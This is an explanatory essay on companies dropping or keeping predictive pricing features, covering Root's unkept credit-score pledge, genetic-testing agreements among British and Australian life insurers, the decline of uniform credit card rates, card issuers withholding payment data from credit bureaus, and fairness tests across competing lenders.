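Root, based in Columbus, Ohio, started selling insurance in 2016. Applicants took a "test drive" of two to four weeks, while a phone app recorded their driving. In its *Prospectus* (2020), issued before it went public that October, Root said it refused to quote for the 10 to 15% of drivers it judged riskiest. It expected to win low-risk drivers from traditional insurers, which would become less competitive for those drivers and keep the high-risk ones.

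On 6 August 2020, Root promised to stop using credit scores, one of the features its rivals relied on, to price car insurance. In *We're dropping credit score from car insurance pricing by 2025. Here's why* (2020), it argued that credit scores penalised immigrants, people with large medical bills and others who might be excellent drivers. Root wrote that it could not make the change alone, and that regulators or legislators would have to approve any new scoring model. It said it was "beginning the process" of removing credit scores by 2025. In a press release the same day, Root stated more flatly that it would eliminate them by then.

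The announcement included a survey in which two-thirds of Americans did not know that credit scores affect car insurance prices. After learning this, 63% considered it completely unfair. The survey does not show that people with good credit, the customers Root would have needed to keep, would pay more to avoid the practice.

At the time, the promise seemed unlikely to cost Root much. In December 2020 Root said credit scores played "a relatively small role" in its pricing, far below the industry average. Its prospectus had also cited the actuarial firm Milliman as finding that Root's driving score was almost ten times as predictive as a leading outside provider's. But that comparison covered only driving scores, so it did not show how much a credit score would add to a model that already used Root's driving data.

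### A ban in Washington, and filings elsewhere

In 2021 Washington State's insurance commissioner banned the use of credit history through an emergency rule and proposed another rule to continue the ban. Root wrote to his office in August to support the proposal. The company had sped up its plans to enter the state because of the emergency rule, and had already applied for approval of "credit-free" prices there. In September it wrote again to back a revised draft. A state court overturned the ban in 2022.

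Root kept using credit data where it was free to choose. *Root's broken promise*, an article on the insurance news site Coverager, describes two filings from around the time of the deadline. In Nevada, Root asked regulators for an 8.2% price increase affecting fewer than 4,000 policyholders. The filing showed that Root sorted customers into tiers using a score from the credit bureau TransUnion, which it updated every 36 months. Customers could also ask for a review once a year, which could move them to a better tier but not a worse one. In North Carolina, where Root was about to start selling car insurance, it planned to use another TransUnion product.

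The condition about regulators does not explain these filings. Root had prepared prices without credit data for Washington and could have asked North Carolina to approve similar prices. Instead it asked to use credit data there, although it had no existing customers in the state whose prices would have to change.

Root's stated ambitions also shrank. In the prospectus it hoped to remove "all correlation variables", meaning features that predict claims without causing them, and said it would begin with credit scores. In its annual report for 2021, Root still hoped to replace all of them but no longer mentioned the pledge in that passage. In Root's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed that February, after the pledge's 2025 deadline had passed, the company hoped to replace "most" such inputs over time and again gave credit scores as an example.

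### From heavy losses to profit

Root was losing money when it made the promise, and its losses continued over the next two years. In 2019 it had a net loss of $282 million on revenue of $290 million. An insurer's combined ratio is its claims and expenses as a percentage of its premiums, so anything above 100% is a loss before investment income. Jacobs and Javed (2023) reported in *Insurtech Root's private auto combined ratio tops 200% for 2nd straight year* that Root's ratio for car insurance rose from 187% in 2020 to 257% in 2021 and 277% in 2022. The average for the property and casualty industry in 2022 was about 112%.

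In January 2022 Root laid off about a fifth of its staff. Its shares had fallen from an initial price of $27 to below $2. In *Underwriting, pricing woes lead to major layoffs at Root*, the industry analyst Kaenan Hertz told Jacobs and Rupawala (2022) that he thought the company was good at attracting customers but poor at keeping them. He also thought it had not worked out how to price risk, and pointed to its repeated overhauls of its pricing model.

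Root then raised its prices sharply, and its number of policies fell by 38% in 2022. Root was still using credit scores, so the fall was not a result of giving them up.

The company later recovered. In an interview with S&P Global, *Root CEO eyes nationwide presence after best-ever quarter* (2024), chief executive Alex Timm credited a system that combined data from phones and cars with "all the traditional underwriting variables", which he said helped Root win lower-risk drivers. Root reported a 2025 profit of $40 million and about $1.5 billion in premiums, according to MarketBeat (2026). Better use of driving data, higher prices and lower spending may all have contributed, so the recovery does not show how much credit scores were worth to Root.

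### Where no insurer may use scores

The clearest examples of insurers selling without credit scores come from states that ban their use. California, Massachusetts and Hawaii had such bans when Root made its pledge. Root sells in California and lists it among the four states where it has most of its customers. California also bars Root and its competitors from using telematics. Root can evidently sell insurance without credit scores or telematics, its main predictive feature, when rivals face the same limits, although its California business may be more or less profitable than the rest.

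The Federal Trade Commission examined whether such bans reduce uninsured driving, since more high-risk drivers may go without insurance if scores make it more expensive. From 1996 to 2003, claims involving uninsured drivers rose relative to other injury claims in states that allowed scores, and fell slightly in the four states, including New Jersey, that did not allow them at the time. But most of the difference arose between 1997 and 2000, when scores probably did not yet affect most people's premiums. Local changes could also have produced the difference, because the comparison group had only four states.

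Newer evidence that bans change prices comes from home insurance. Blonz, Hossain and colleagues found that a low credit score raises a homeowner's premium about as much as it raises a mortgage rate. The link between credit scores and premiums is considerably weaker in states that ban insurers from using credit information. A rule that binds every insurer can therefore keep most of a predictive feature's effect out of prices, although insurers may still use other facts that are correlated with it.

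### Why Root kept the scores

Root may have broken its promise because it feared cream-skimming, in which rivals take a firm's best customers. More than 90% of American car insurers used credit scores when Root made the promise. If Root had been the only one to drop them, it would have overcharged safe drivers with good credit relative to safe drivers with bad credit, and other insurers could have used credit scores to pick out the overcharged drivers. Root attracted customers largely through low prices, so it could not count on much loyalty.

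Driving data may also have replaced less of the credit score than Root had hoped. The repeated pricing overhauls, Timm's remark about traditional variables and the change from "all" to "most" support this. Root's way of selling changed too. Someone buying a car from Carvana, an online dealer that sells Root's policies, needs insurance at once, but Root's test drive takes several weeks. Root now gives customers who need cover immediately a quote based on traditional variables. Partnerships such as the one with Carvana brought in nearly half of Root's new policies in the last quarter of 2025.

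These explanations depend on each other. If driving data had captured everything a credit score predicts, Root would have overcharged almost no one by dropping the score, and rivals could not have lured away its best customers. If rivals had been unable to use credit scores, as in California, Root would have had much less to lose from somewhat less accurate prices. Most likely, credit scores still added useful information, and Root did not want to be the only insurer without it.

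Root's support for the Washington ban fits this view but does not prove it. A ban would have protected Root from rivals that used credit scores. It would also have taken away a tool that Root said those rivals relied on more than it did, so Root had a commercial reason to support a ban even if it never feared losing customers by acting alone.

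## Life insurers that agreed not to use genetic tests

British life insurers gave up a predictive feature together, so they avoided the problem Root faced by acting alone. Since 2001 they have agreed with the government to ignore nearly all genetic tests that forecast illness, although no law requires it. Australian insurers adopted a weaker agreement in 2019, and Parliament replaced it with a ban in 2026. There is no sign that an insurer in either country broke the agreement to win healthier customers.

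### What the British insurers promised

The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the insurers' trade body, made the first agreement with the government in 2001. The sixth version, the UK government and ABI's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2018), has no end date. The previous version lapsed every three years unless both sides extended it, according to ABI's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* page.

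The code distinguishes diagnostic tests, which look for the cause of existing symptoms, from predictive tests, which look for a risk of future disease in people without symptoms. Insurers may use a diagnostic result as they would use a blood test. They may ask for a predictive result only if the code lists the condition and the customer wants more than a set amount of cover. For life insurance, that amount is £500,000 and the only listed condition is Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease. It eventually affects nearly everyone who carries the full form of the faulty gene, so a positive result is very informative to an insurer. The code also sets limits for critical illness and income protection insurance, but these currently have no effect because it lists no conditions for either type of policy.

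Insurers may not pressure anyone to take a test, and they may not ask for results from research studies or from relatives. But customers may volunteer favorable results. Someone whose mother had Huntington's disease can get a lower price by showing that he did not inherit it.

The insurers largely monitor themselves. Each appoints a senior underwriter, who assesses applicants' risks, to log every genetic result that applicants disclose. A senior manager confirms each year that the firm has complied, and the firm reports any complaints to the ABI. The latest three-year review, the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), counted five complaints in 2024, and the companies and customers resolved them all. The low number is weak evidence of good behaviour, since applicants who have never heard of the code are unlikely to complain about a breach.

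The review also gives a better reason to think the code costs insurers little. Insurers can apply to add a condition to the list if they show that hidden test results would materially raise premiums, and in more than 20 years they have never done so. They may have feared bad publicity, but a serious loss would probably have led them to apply anyway.

### Australia's weaker agreement

In 2018 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that life insurers stop using predictive genetic information, and that the government monitor whether a law was needed. The insurers' trade body introduced a partial moratorium in July 2019. Members could not ask for genetic results unless a customer's total cover would exceed A$500,000 for death or permanent disability, with lower limits for other policies.

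Above those limits, Australian insurers could use a test for any condition, whereas British insurers can use only the test for Huntington's disease. The limits were also fairly low. According to the Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing results in life insurance underwriting* (2023), individual policies paid an average of A$713,959 on death. A few very large policies may have raised that average, so it does not show that most customers exceeded the limit. In Britain, 93% of new life policies in 2024 were below £500,000.

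The government paid a team led by Monash University to study how well the moratorium worked. The team's final report found that insurers had in some cases asked about genetic tests when the moratorium forbade it, and that customers had few ways to enforce the rules, according to Monash University's *Laws needed to prevent gene-based life insurance discrimination*. The report did not name the insurers, according to Insurance Business' *CALI responds to calls for ban on genetic test results*.

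It is much less clear how often insurers broke the rules. For *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (2023), Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues surveyed 367 people who had taken a genetic test or could have done so. Fifty-three said their results had made it harder to get insurance, including 12 who had difficulty after the moratorium began. Some of the 12 may have wanted cover above the limits or already had a diagnosis, so these were not necessarily breaches. The industry's own figures look better. In the first half of 2021, insurers received 846 applications that included a genetic result. The result led to worse terms in 73 cases, all above the limits, and to better terms in 111. But these figures leave out anyone the rules had discouraged from applying.

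An agreement that relies on complaints also needs customers who know about it, but 84% of the people Tiller and colleagues asked had never heard of the moratorium. Muller, Gallacher and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 people for *Uninsurable because of a genetic test*. One woman had learned of the moratorium and written to her insurer to dispute the exclusions on her policy. She said she would probably have accepted them if she hadn't known about it.

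The Monash team concluded that self-regulation had failed and called for a law. The Actuaries Institute, in *Genetics and life insurance*, questioned how well the research supported that conclusion but agreed that some of the findings justified further action. By late 2023 the insurers themselves wanted the government to regulate. Their new trade body, whose members had 99% of the market, later publicly supported a ban, according to LSJ's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers*.

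Parliament passed the ban on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 8 October. It applies to policies of any size. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that insurers may neither seek genetic results nor use them in deciding whom to insure and on what terms. If a customer volunteers a result, insurers may use it only with written consent and only if it does the customer no harm. They may still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a relative. Cueto (2026) reports in *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* that firms that break the law face penalties of up to A$1.65 million. The financial regulator enforces the ban, and an independent body hears complaints. The government will review the law after five years.

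Competition destroyed Blue Cross's single premium, but the Australian government replaced the moratorium because it protected too few people and too few of them trusted it.

### Why the British code has held

Nearly all British life insurers have made the same promise. The ABI makes the code a condition of membership, and most insurers outside the ABI have signed it too. Even if a firm refuses to sign, the ombudsman who hears customers' complaints is likely to refer to the code. Because so many firms have signed, an insurer that keeps its promise has few rivals who can exploit it. But wide participation does not explain why members stay, since any of them could resign and start asking for test results.

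Insurers may stay in the code because they would gain little by leaving, since few applicants have had predictive tests. In 2024 insurers learned of 2,700 predictive results, about twice as many as in 2015. Insurers do not ask for these results, so more applicants have them than this count shows, but the number was probably small for most of the time the code has existed.

Insurers can also use family history, which gives them part of the information a test would. The child of someone with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and an insurer can charge for that risk without seeing a test. If the child tests negative, he can disclose the result and pay less. A better-informed rival trying to cream-skim would look for people like this, with a worrying family history and a clear test, but the code already lets every insurer offer them a better price.

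The threat of legislation explains less, at least in Britain. The code contains no such threat, and England's chief medical officer reviewed the subject in 2016 and supported keeping a "flexible semi-voluntary regulatory structure". In Australia the threat was more explicit, and the insurers adopted their moratorium the year after the parliamentary committee raised the possibility of a law. The threat may have led them to act, but they still offered less than the British insurers had.

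Of these explanations, the small number of results seems the most important. It is also the one most likely to change.

### The cost of customers who know their results

Insurers worry that people who learn they are likely to fall ill will buy more insurance without disclosing this to the insurer. This risk comes from applicants and affects every insurer, even if all of them keep their promise. It is a particular concern in life insurance because insurers usually cannot change a policy's terms once it has started, and some policies last 50 years.

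Actuaries and economists disagree about how much it would cost insurers not to use genetic tests. The Australian Treasury cites a 2009 American study by Oster and colleagues, in which people were up to five times as likely to buy long-term care insurance after testing positive for Huntington's disease. It also cites several actuarial reports for Canada's privacy commissioner, which concluded that a complete ban on using genetic results would have a negligible effect on the market at the time. Canada introduced a ban in 2017. The Treasury found limited evidence of the feared harm in countries with such restrictions, and British research in 2021 found no sign of significant harm to insurers.

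These findings are compatible, because the cost depends on how many people have taken tests as well as on how strongly they respond. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 2,000 carry a gene variant that raises their expected claims from 300 a year to 1,500. If nobody knows who the carriers are, and one person in ten buys insurance, the break-even premium is 324, which already covers the carriers' higher claims. Costs rise only when carriers learn their results and become more likely to buy. The table shows the new break-even premium, assuming nobody else changes their behaviour.

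| Carriers who know are | 10% of carriers tested | 50% tested | All tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely to buy | 326 (+1%) | 336 (+4%) | 347 (+7%) |
| Five times as likely to buy | 333 (+3%) | 369 (+14%) | 411 (+27%) |

The numbers are invented, and the bottom row assumes that every carrier responds as people do to an exceptionally severe disease. The table also ignores that carriers might buy larger policies, which would raise the cost further, or have preventive surgery or regular scans, which would reduce their claims. Still, a cost that is negligible when few people have taken tests can become substantial when most have.

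Britain is moving in that direction. The government wants a genomic health service open to everyone in England by the end of the decade. It also plans a study, led by Genomics England, to sequence the genomes of up to 150,000 adults, starting in 2027. Another research programme, Our Future Health, aims to recruit up to five million people and offer them the chance to learn their risk of disease. The code never requires participants to disclose results obtained only through research, however much cover they want. Screening healthy people would also find carriers with no known family history of the disease, so insurers would learn less from family history about the people who knew they were at risk.

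A ban that succeeds in making people less afraid of taking tests can add to this cost. Monash University's *Genetic discrimination ban paves the way for expansion of life-saving DNA screening* welcomed the Australian law because it should reduce that fear. If more people find treatable diseases early, insurers may recover some of the cost through fewer claims.

The British code has a partial safeguard. Its limit for Huntington's disease stops people who know they have the gene from buying a multimillion-pound policy without telling the insurer, unless they learned of it through research. The ABI could also ask to add conditions to the list, or conclude that the agreement no longer allowed its members to offer affordable insurance.

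### If one insurer broke ranks

An insurer that started asking for test results would create a different problem, cream-skimming. It could offer a lower premium to everyone except people who knew they carried a harmful gene variant.

The same example shows how tempting this would be. Suppose that 10% of carriers have taken a test and are five times as likely to buy, so the other insurers charge 333. Without the carriers who know their results, the defector's customers would cost it about 322 each, because it still could not identify carriers who had never taken a test. The overcharge is 12, much less than the acquisition cost of 50 in the car insurance example. If the acquisition cost were the same here, the constraint would survive even if customers had no loyalty.

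If every carrier had taken a test, the others would charge 411 while the defector's customers would cost only 300, an overcharge of 111. Customers would need a loyalty value of at least 61 to stay. Defecting would then be profitable unless leaving the ABI, bad publicity or a new law cost the defector more than it gained.

Insurers have probably not been much tempted to break the code so far. Its record shows that an industry can keep a promise for 25 years when breaking it would bring little gain, but it is much weaker evidence of what members would do if the gain were large.

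A defector would at least be easy to notice, because it would have to ask applicants about their tests, whereas a car insurer can buy a credit score without the driver realising. In the example, where every genetic carrier has been tested, a law like Australia's would stop the defector but leave the premium at 411.

### When more of the losses are insured

A higher premium is not necessarily bad for the public. In *Can price collars increase insurance loss coverage?*, Chatterjee, Hao and colleagues (2024) judge pricing rules by "loss coverage", the amount of a population's expected losses that insurance covers. By this measure, insuring one person with expected losses of 1,500 does as much good as insuring five people with expected losses of 300 each.

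Suppose every carrier in the example has taken a test. If insurers are allowed to use the results, 9,800 ordinary customers buy cover at 300. Carriers have to pay 1,500, so perhaps only 100 of them buy cover. Insurance then covers expected losses of 3.09 million a year.

Suppose insurers must ignore the results, and 1,000 carriers buy. The premium rises and some ordinary customers give up their insurance. If 15% of them do, the premium settles at about 429. The number of people with insurance falls from 9,900 to 9,330, but their total expected losses rise to about 4 million. The 15% figure is roughly what one would expect from the research on term life insurance that Siegelman cites.

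Loss coverage would fall below its original level only if more than about 46% of ordinary customers left. Chatterjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. Charging everyone the same price covers more losses than full risk-based pricing if low-risk people respond weakly enough to price compared with high-risk people, and fewer if they respond strongly enough. In between, capping the ratio between an insurer's highest and lowest prices may work best, but only if both groups are quite sensitive to price.

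They admit that other goals are reasonable too. Someone who cares about how many families have any life insurance would count the 570 fewer customers as a loss. The ordinary customers who stay also pay 129 more a year than they would under risk-based pricing.

The argument supports a rule for all insurers, as does Siegelman's defence of community rating. It is little help to an insurer acting alone, because that insurer's healthy customers can switch to a rival without reducing loss coverage.

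## Lending: uniform interest rates and shared repayment data

Around 1990 most American credit card companies charged all their customers the same interest rate, usually about 18%. Ten years later a large company might have hundreds of rates, most of them tied to the customer's risk of default. Card companies also used to tell credit bureaus how much each customer paid each month, but several of the largest stopped between 2013 and 2015. The companies had never promised to continue either practice, but competition for the most profitable customers helped end both.

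### One rate of about 18%

*Credit Card Pricing Developments and Their Disclosure* (Furletti 2003) explains that card companies in the 1980s typically offered one or two cards, each with a single rate. They rejected applicants who seemed too risky and charged everyone else as if they were equally likely to repay. *Risk-based Pricing of Interest Rates in Household Loan Markets* (Edelberg 2003) describes how other lenders similarly posted one "house rate" for each type of loan well after they had begun using credit scores to decide whom to reject.

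Lenders charged a single rate more because of cost than principle. Setting a rate for each borrower takes a lot of data and good statistical models, and both were expensive until the 1990s. Between 1990 and 1995 alone, the cost of storing data fell by a factor of more than 21.

A single rate overcharges safe borrowers, just as a pooled insurance premium overcharges safe drivers. Suppose a lender has 80 safe customers, who cost it 2% of their balances each year in defaults, and 20 risky ones, who cost it 12%. Funding and running costs add 10%. The lender breaks even at 14%, but the safe customers cost it only 12%. On a balance of $5,000, each of them overpays by $100 a year. If a rival spends $150 to win a customer who stays for three years, that comes to $50 a year, so the rival can offer her a lower rate and still profit. On a balance of $1,000, she overpays by only $20 a year, and the rival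 would lose money by pursuing her. A customer who pays her bill in full every month owes no interest, so the rate doesn't matter to her. Rivals are therefore most likely to poach safe customers with large balances.

In practice, card companies were charging well above the break-even rate. Ausubel (1991), in *The Failure of Competition in the Credit Card Market*, found that the largest earned three to five times the ordinary rate of return in banking from 1983 to 1988. About 4,000 companies issued cards and no regulations kept new ones out, so one would have expected somebody to cut rates. Ausubel attributes this partly to people choosing cards without considering how likely they were to pay interest. A lower rate does not attract someone who expects never to pay it, so for the lender this inattention worked like a high loyalty value.

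### The newcomers

In the 1980s, American Express made an early attempt to sell to safe borrowers with its Optima card, which it offered only to people who had been members for at least a year and had solid credit histories. According to a commentary published by FEE, a free-market foundation, Optima had not started a price war, but the market might divide into separate tiers for customers of different risk.

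Competition grew stronger a few years later, largely because companies from outside banking, such as General Motors, Ford and General Electric, entered the market with cheaper cards. They and other companies offered these cards particularly to people with good credit histories. According to the GAO's *U.S. Credit Card Industry* (1994), the share of accounts with an interest rate of 16.5% or less rose from 9% in 1990 to 39% in 1992. The GAO warned that riskier customers might keep paying more than 18%.

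Some early cuts were untargeted. In 1993 Citibank was offering 15.4% to every new applicant and nearly all its existing customers, most of whom had been paying 19.7% a few years before. Politics may have contributed, since President Bush had complained about card rates in 1991 and the Senate had voted to cap them. Companies with such large profit margins could also afford to cut everyone's rate for a while before they had to distinguish between customers.

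Switching also became easier. Card companies mailed five times as many offers in 2001 as in 1991, about five a month to each household that received any. Many let new customers transfer existing debt at a very low introductory rate, and most dropped their annual fees. These offers seem a better explanation for the fall in card rates than growing awareness of interest rates, which Furletti also credits, because they put a lower rate in front of people who would never have looked for one. In the surveys he cites, the share of cardholders who knew their rate rose from 27% in 1969 to 71% in 1977, and then only to 91% by 2000, so most of the increase came long before card rates began to fall.

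The average interest rate paid by credit card customers who carried a balance fell from 17.4% in 1992 to 14.2% in 2001. The gap between card rates and the six-month Treasury bill rate narrowed by about as much, so cheaper funding does not explain the fall.

### What replaced the single rate

Under the single rate, profits from safe customers had covered losses on risky ones. Furletti concludes that competition forced lenders to end this subsidy, and that any lender slow to price by risk would have faced serious adverse selection. By 2002 the safest customers were paying up to eight percentage points less than the riskiest. By 2014 risk-based pricing was central to most card plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on the Profitability of Credit Card Operations*.

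Edelberg measured the change across several kinds of loan, using national surveys of household finances from 1983 to 1998. She estimated how much more interest a household paid if its chance of bankruptcy was one percentage point higher. During the mid-1990s this premium doubled for car loans, tripled for first mortgages and rose almost sixfold for second mortgages. It also increased for most unsecured loans, though less consistently.

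Borrowing became relatively cheaper for safe households, and they increased their borrowing the most. Some very risky households that lenders would once have rejected could now get loans, but at such high rates that their total borrowing rose less than other people's or even fell. The old system had therefore been less generous to risky borrowers than it looked, because it subsidised only those who managed to pass the lending threshold.

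Pricing by risk can also be very profitable for the lender that adopts it. In *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) estimated that credit scoring raised a large car-loan company's profit by roughly $1,000 per loan. Turning away high-risk applicants and offering larger loans to low-risk ones contributed about equally to the gain. A lender that gave up scoring would earn less even if no competitor took its customers, because it would make more bad loans.

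In testimony to the Senate, Levitin (2009) disputed that card companies really price by risk. He argued that the premium for risk was only a minor part of what cards cost, and that lenders had reached more people by relying on fees. Furletti's evidence partly supports him, because it shows that as interest rates fell, companies made more use of fees and of "penalty" rates for customers who paid late. The spread in what people actually pay can therefore be smaller or larger than the spread in advertised rates. The end of the single rate also did not make card debt permanently cheap. The average rate on general-purpose cards reached 25.2% in 2024, according to the *Consumer Credit Card Market Report* (2025) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator.

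Airline cards charged around 18.9% plus an annual fee, yet attracted low-risk business travellers who wanted the frequent-flyer miles. Many of them may have paid in full each month and so ignored the rate. But the miles were also valuable to the customers a rival would have wanted, whereas few safe borrowers would pay extra to subsidise risky ones.

### Single rates that governments maintain

The interest rate on US federal student loans still doesn't depend on the borrower's risk of default. Congress ties the rate to the government's own borrowing costs, and every undergraduate who borrows in a given year pays the same rate (6.39% in 2025–26), including those who are likely to drop out.

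Private companies such as SoFi pick out graduates with good incomes and credit records and refinance their student loans at lower rates. For a graduate who owes $40,000, moving from 6.39% to 5% saves about $550 in the first year. The graduates who refinance are the least likely to default, so the government keeps a riskier group of borrowers.

In the example of the hundred drivers, the insurer has to raise its price at this point, and more customers leave. The student loan rate does not rise, because the formula does not depend on who remains. Taxpayers cover the loss, and the next-safest graduates have no more reason to leave than before. Graduates who refinance also give up federal protections, such as repayments linked to income, which may be valuable even to those who do not expect to need them.

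This policy's effect on rates may already have been visible in the 1990s. Edelberg found that education loans had remarkably low rates, which varied about as little as rates on loans secured by property. She suggested that the government's role might explain this, although student debts are also harder to discharge in bankruptcy.

A government can also make borrowers look alike to every lender at once. Chile once deleted many people's past defaults from the national registry, so no lender could use it to pick out the people who had never defaulted. According to *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, pooling the two groups could in theory either raise or lower total borrowing and welfare. The deletion happened only once, and new defaults still went on the registry. Within three years it listed nearly as many people as before.

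### Telling rivals who the good customers are

When a lender reports a customer's payments to a credit bureau, it gives competitors data that helps them predict whether that customer will repay a loan. American lenders report voluntarily, and they can buy other lenders' data without contributing their own. They have some reason to report, since borrowers are more likely to repay if a default will appear on their record. But they also risk showing competitors which customers are worth poaching.

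That risk was small for card companies until 2013. A credit report might show that two people each owed $3,000 on their cards, without showing that one was paying the minimum and accruing interest while the other had spent $3,000 that month and was about to pay it all. Both can be profitable, the first through interest and the second through interchange, the fee that shops pay the card company on each purchase. A lender could have told them apart by comparing a year or more of old reports, but buying and processing these was expensive and legally risky.

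In 2013 the credit bureau TransUnion began selling a product called Trended Data, which combined past balances and payments to estimate how much each person spent and borrowed. The other two national bureaus had launched similar products by 2015. Lenders could use these products to choose which people to send offers to.

Two of the six largest card companies had not reported payments since at least 2012. A third stopped in 2014, a fourth followed that year, and the last two stopped in 2015 (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025, *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets*). In the credit records used in the paper, the share of card accounts with payment data fell from 89% in November 2013 to 36% in December 2022.

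Lenders kept reporting payments on other kinds of loan. The table suggests they did so because most people with a mortgage or car loan pay the scheduled amount, so a competitor learns little from the size of the payment.

| Type of loan | Payments at or close to the scheduled amount | Accounts with payment data, 2013 | Accounts with payment data, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 26% | 89% (peak) | 36% |
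| Car loan | 89% | 79% | 98% |
| Mortgage | 91% | 84% | 99.6% |
| Unsecured personal loan | 85% | 74% | 98% |

Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad also estimated how much payment data helps to predict a card customer's value over ten years. The data improved predictions of interchange income net of rewards by 31%, but improved predictions of interest and fee income net of bad debts by only 4%. It was useful mainly for finding big spenders, who are profitable even if they never borrow.

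The lenders that stopped reporting had the most to lose. On average, their customers spent 31% more than customers of lenders that kept reporting, and generated 36% more income from interest and fees after bad debts. By 2015, the payment records still available to competitors came disproportionately from the least attractive customers.

### Why the others followed

In 2022 the CFPB asked the six companies why they did not report payments. According to the CFPB's *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data*, their answers suggested that they wanted to make it harder for competitors to offer better deals to their more profitable and less risky customers. A few said they had seen others stop reporting and did not want to be at a "competitive disadvantage". American Banker's *CFPB hammers big card issuers for 'suppressing' credit reporting data* reports that one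 company did not think the benefits outweighed its "proprietary interests", and another did not think reporting was worth the cost.

Before the companies replied, CFPB researchers Herman, Kaplan and Mueller (2020) had already suggested in *Payment Amount Furnishing & Consumer Reporting* that card lenders might fear competitors would use the data to "identify and poach" their best customers. Some evidence suggests the fear was justified. After Trended Data appeared, people whose card balances were mostly with lenders that reported payments opened more new cards than people whose payments were hidden. Foley and co-authors found something similar when a non-bank lender's sale of its card accounts to a bank made its customers' records visible to other banks. Those banks then gave the customers higher credit limits, and limits on the original lender's accounts rose in response.

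It is less clear that each departure caused the next. Trended Data gave all the large card companies a reason to stop reporting at about the same time, so each might have stopped even without seeing the others do so. A company also gained by hiding its data, whatever its competitors did, because it could still buy theirs.

But one company's departure could add to the pressure on the rest. Suppose card companies send ten million offers a year to the best customers they can identify. If the lenders that serve half of those customers stop reporting, the other half receive all ten million offers, twice as many each as before. The first large company to stop also showed the others that regulators would not immediately punish it. These effects and the companies' own explanations make some unravelling likely, although the new product probably started it. The CFPB did not investigate whether the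 companies had colluded.

The change hurt some customers. Someone who pays off her card every month is usually a good risk, but her credit report may no longer show this. The CFPB has said that adding the missing data would raise millions of people's credit scores by 20 points or more. Other lenders also lose useful information. The mortgage company Fannie Mae found that Trended Data materially improved its predictions of which loans would go bad.

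None of the six companies told the CFPB when they would resume reporting, and some said they did not intend to. At the start of 2025, the law still did not require them to report. Based on their findings, Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad supported such a requirement.

### Where lenders kept sharing

Credit bureaus launched Trended Data in Canada in 2015 and in Britain in 2019, but card companies in both countries kept reporting payments. In Britain, a lender must contribute data to receive it, and industry agreements forbid using the data for marketing. Britain also caps interchange fees, which makes big spenders less valuable to card companies. Canada does not require lenders to contribute, but lenders there cannot use an individual's data to send that person a card offer and can target only whole areas.

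These rules let lenders use payment data to judge applicants while making it much harder to use the data to find a competitor's customers. An American card company could not have arranged this alone, because it could only report payments to everyone or to no one.

US federal guidelines expressly require lenders that report to credit bureaus to include each customer's credit limit, but not the amount paid, as Consumer Finance Monitor explains in *CFPB issues findings on suppression of actual payment data by major credit card issuers* (2023). Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad found that when the government made reporting limits compulsory, customers whose limits showed they were safer than they had seemed opened more cards with other lenders. Companies have kept reporting limits, even though this helps their competitors just as reporting payments would.

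### When every lender passes a fairness test

A lender can also limit itself by adjusting its decisions to meet a fairness test. One well-known test is "equal opportunity", which requires that people who would repay a loan be equally likely to get one regardless of their group. A lender passes if, for example, it approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in each group.

Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, show that a market can fail this test even if every lender in it passes. In their main model, two lenders each decide whether to offer a loan, and a borrower needs only one offer. The market passes if creditworthy people in both groups are equally likely to get at least one offer.

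Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. For the first group, the lenders use separate models whose mistakes are unrelated. Only 1% of creditworthy people (10% of 10%) are rejected by both, so 99% get a loan. For the second group, neither lender has enough data, so both buy the same model from another company. They reject the same people, so only 90% get a loan.

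In general, if each lender wrongly rejects a share β of creditworthy applicants, and ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions about them, the share rejected by both is

β² + ρβ(1 − β)

The gap between the groups is therefore β(1 − β) times the difference in their correlations, or nine percentage points in the example. The same gap appears if the lenders' mistakes are unrelated but everyone in the first group can apply to both lenders and those in the second to only one. More accurate models reduce the gap in either case.

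The result also depends on a second offer being worthless to someone who already has one. If two offers are worth exactly twice as much as one, the gap from correlated decisions disappears, and if they are worth more, the group judged by identical models does better. A second offer may well have some value, since it lets a borrower choose the cheaper loan.

If only one lender adopts the test, the market can become less fair. In one of the paper's examples, the first lender serves two groups, here called homeowners and renters, and the second serves only homeowners. The first judges renters perfectly but wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy homeowners. The second makes no mistakes, so it lends to those homeowners, and every creditworthy person gets a loan. The first lender then equalises its error rates by rejecting 10% of creditworthy renters as well. It now passes the test, but those renters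 can't get a loan because the second lender doesn't serve them.

To see how often adjustments backfire, Gradwohl and colleagues simulated pairs of lenders using records of about 890,000 loans from the online lender Lending Club. The records do not include race or sex, so they compared borrowers with and without a mortgage. When both simulated lenders served everyone and had only 300 past loans to learn from, making each one fairer widened the gap across the market in more than three-quarters of runs. With 100,000 loans, this happened in 16 to 30% of runs, and it never happened in the version where one lender served only people with mortgages. A large bank with plenty of data therefore has less reason than a small lender to worry that an adjustment will backfire. These results count only how often the gap grew, and the growth could be tiny. In one run the paper describes, the gap rose from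 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

The lenders in this model do not set interest rates or lose customers to each other, so the model leaves out what the test would cost a lender that adopted it alone. Suppose 100 creditworthy people and 50 who would default apply from one group. The lender's scoring model approves 80 of the creditworthy applicants and 10 of those who would default. To match its approval rate for creditworthy applicants in another group, the lender needs to approve 90 of the 100. If it cannot improve its scoring model, it has to approve half of the 60 people it had rejected, chosen at random. That adds 10 good loans and 20 bad ones, which raises the default rate on its loans to this group from 11% to 25%.

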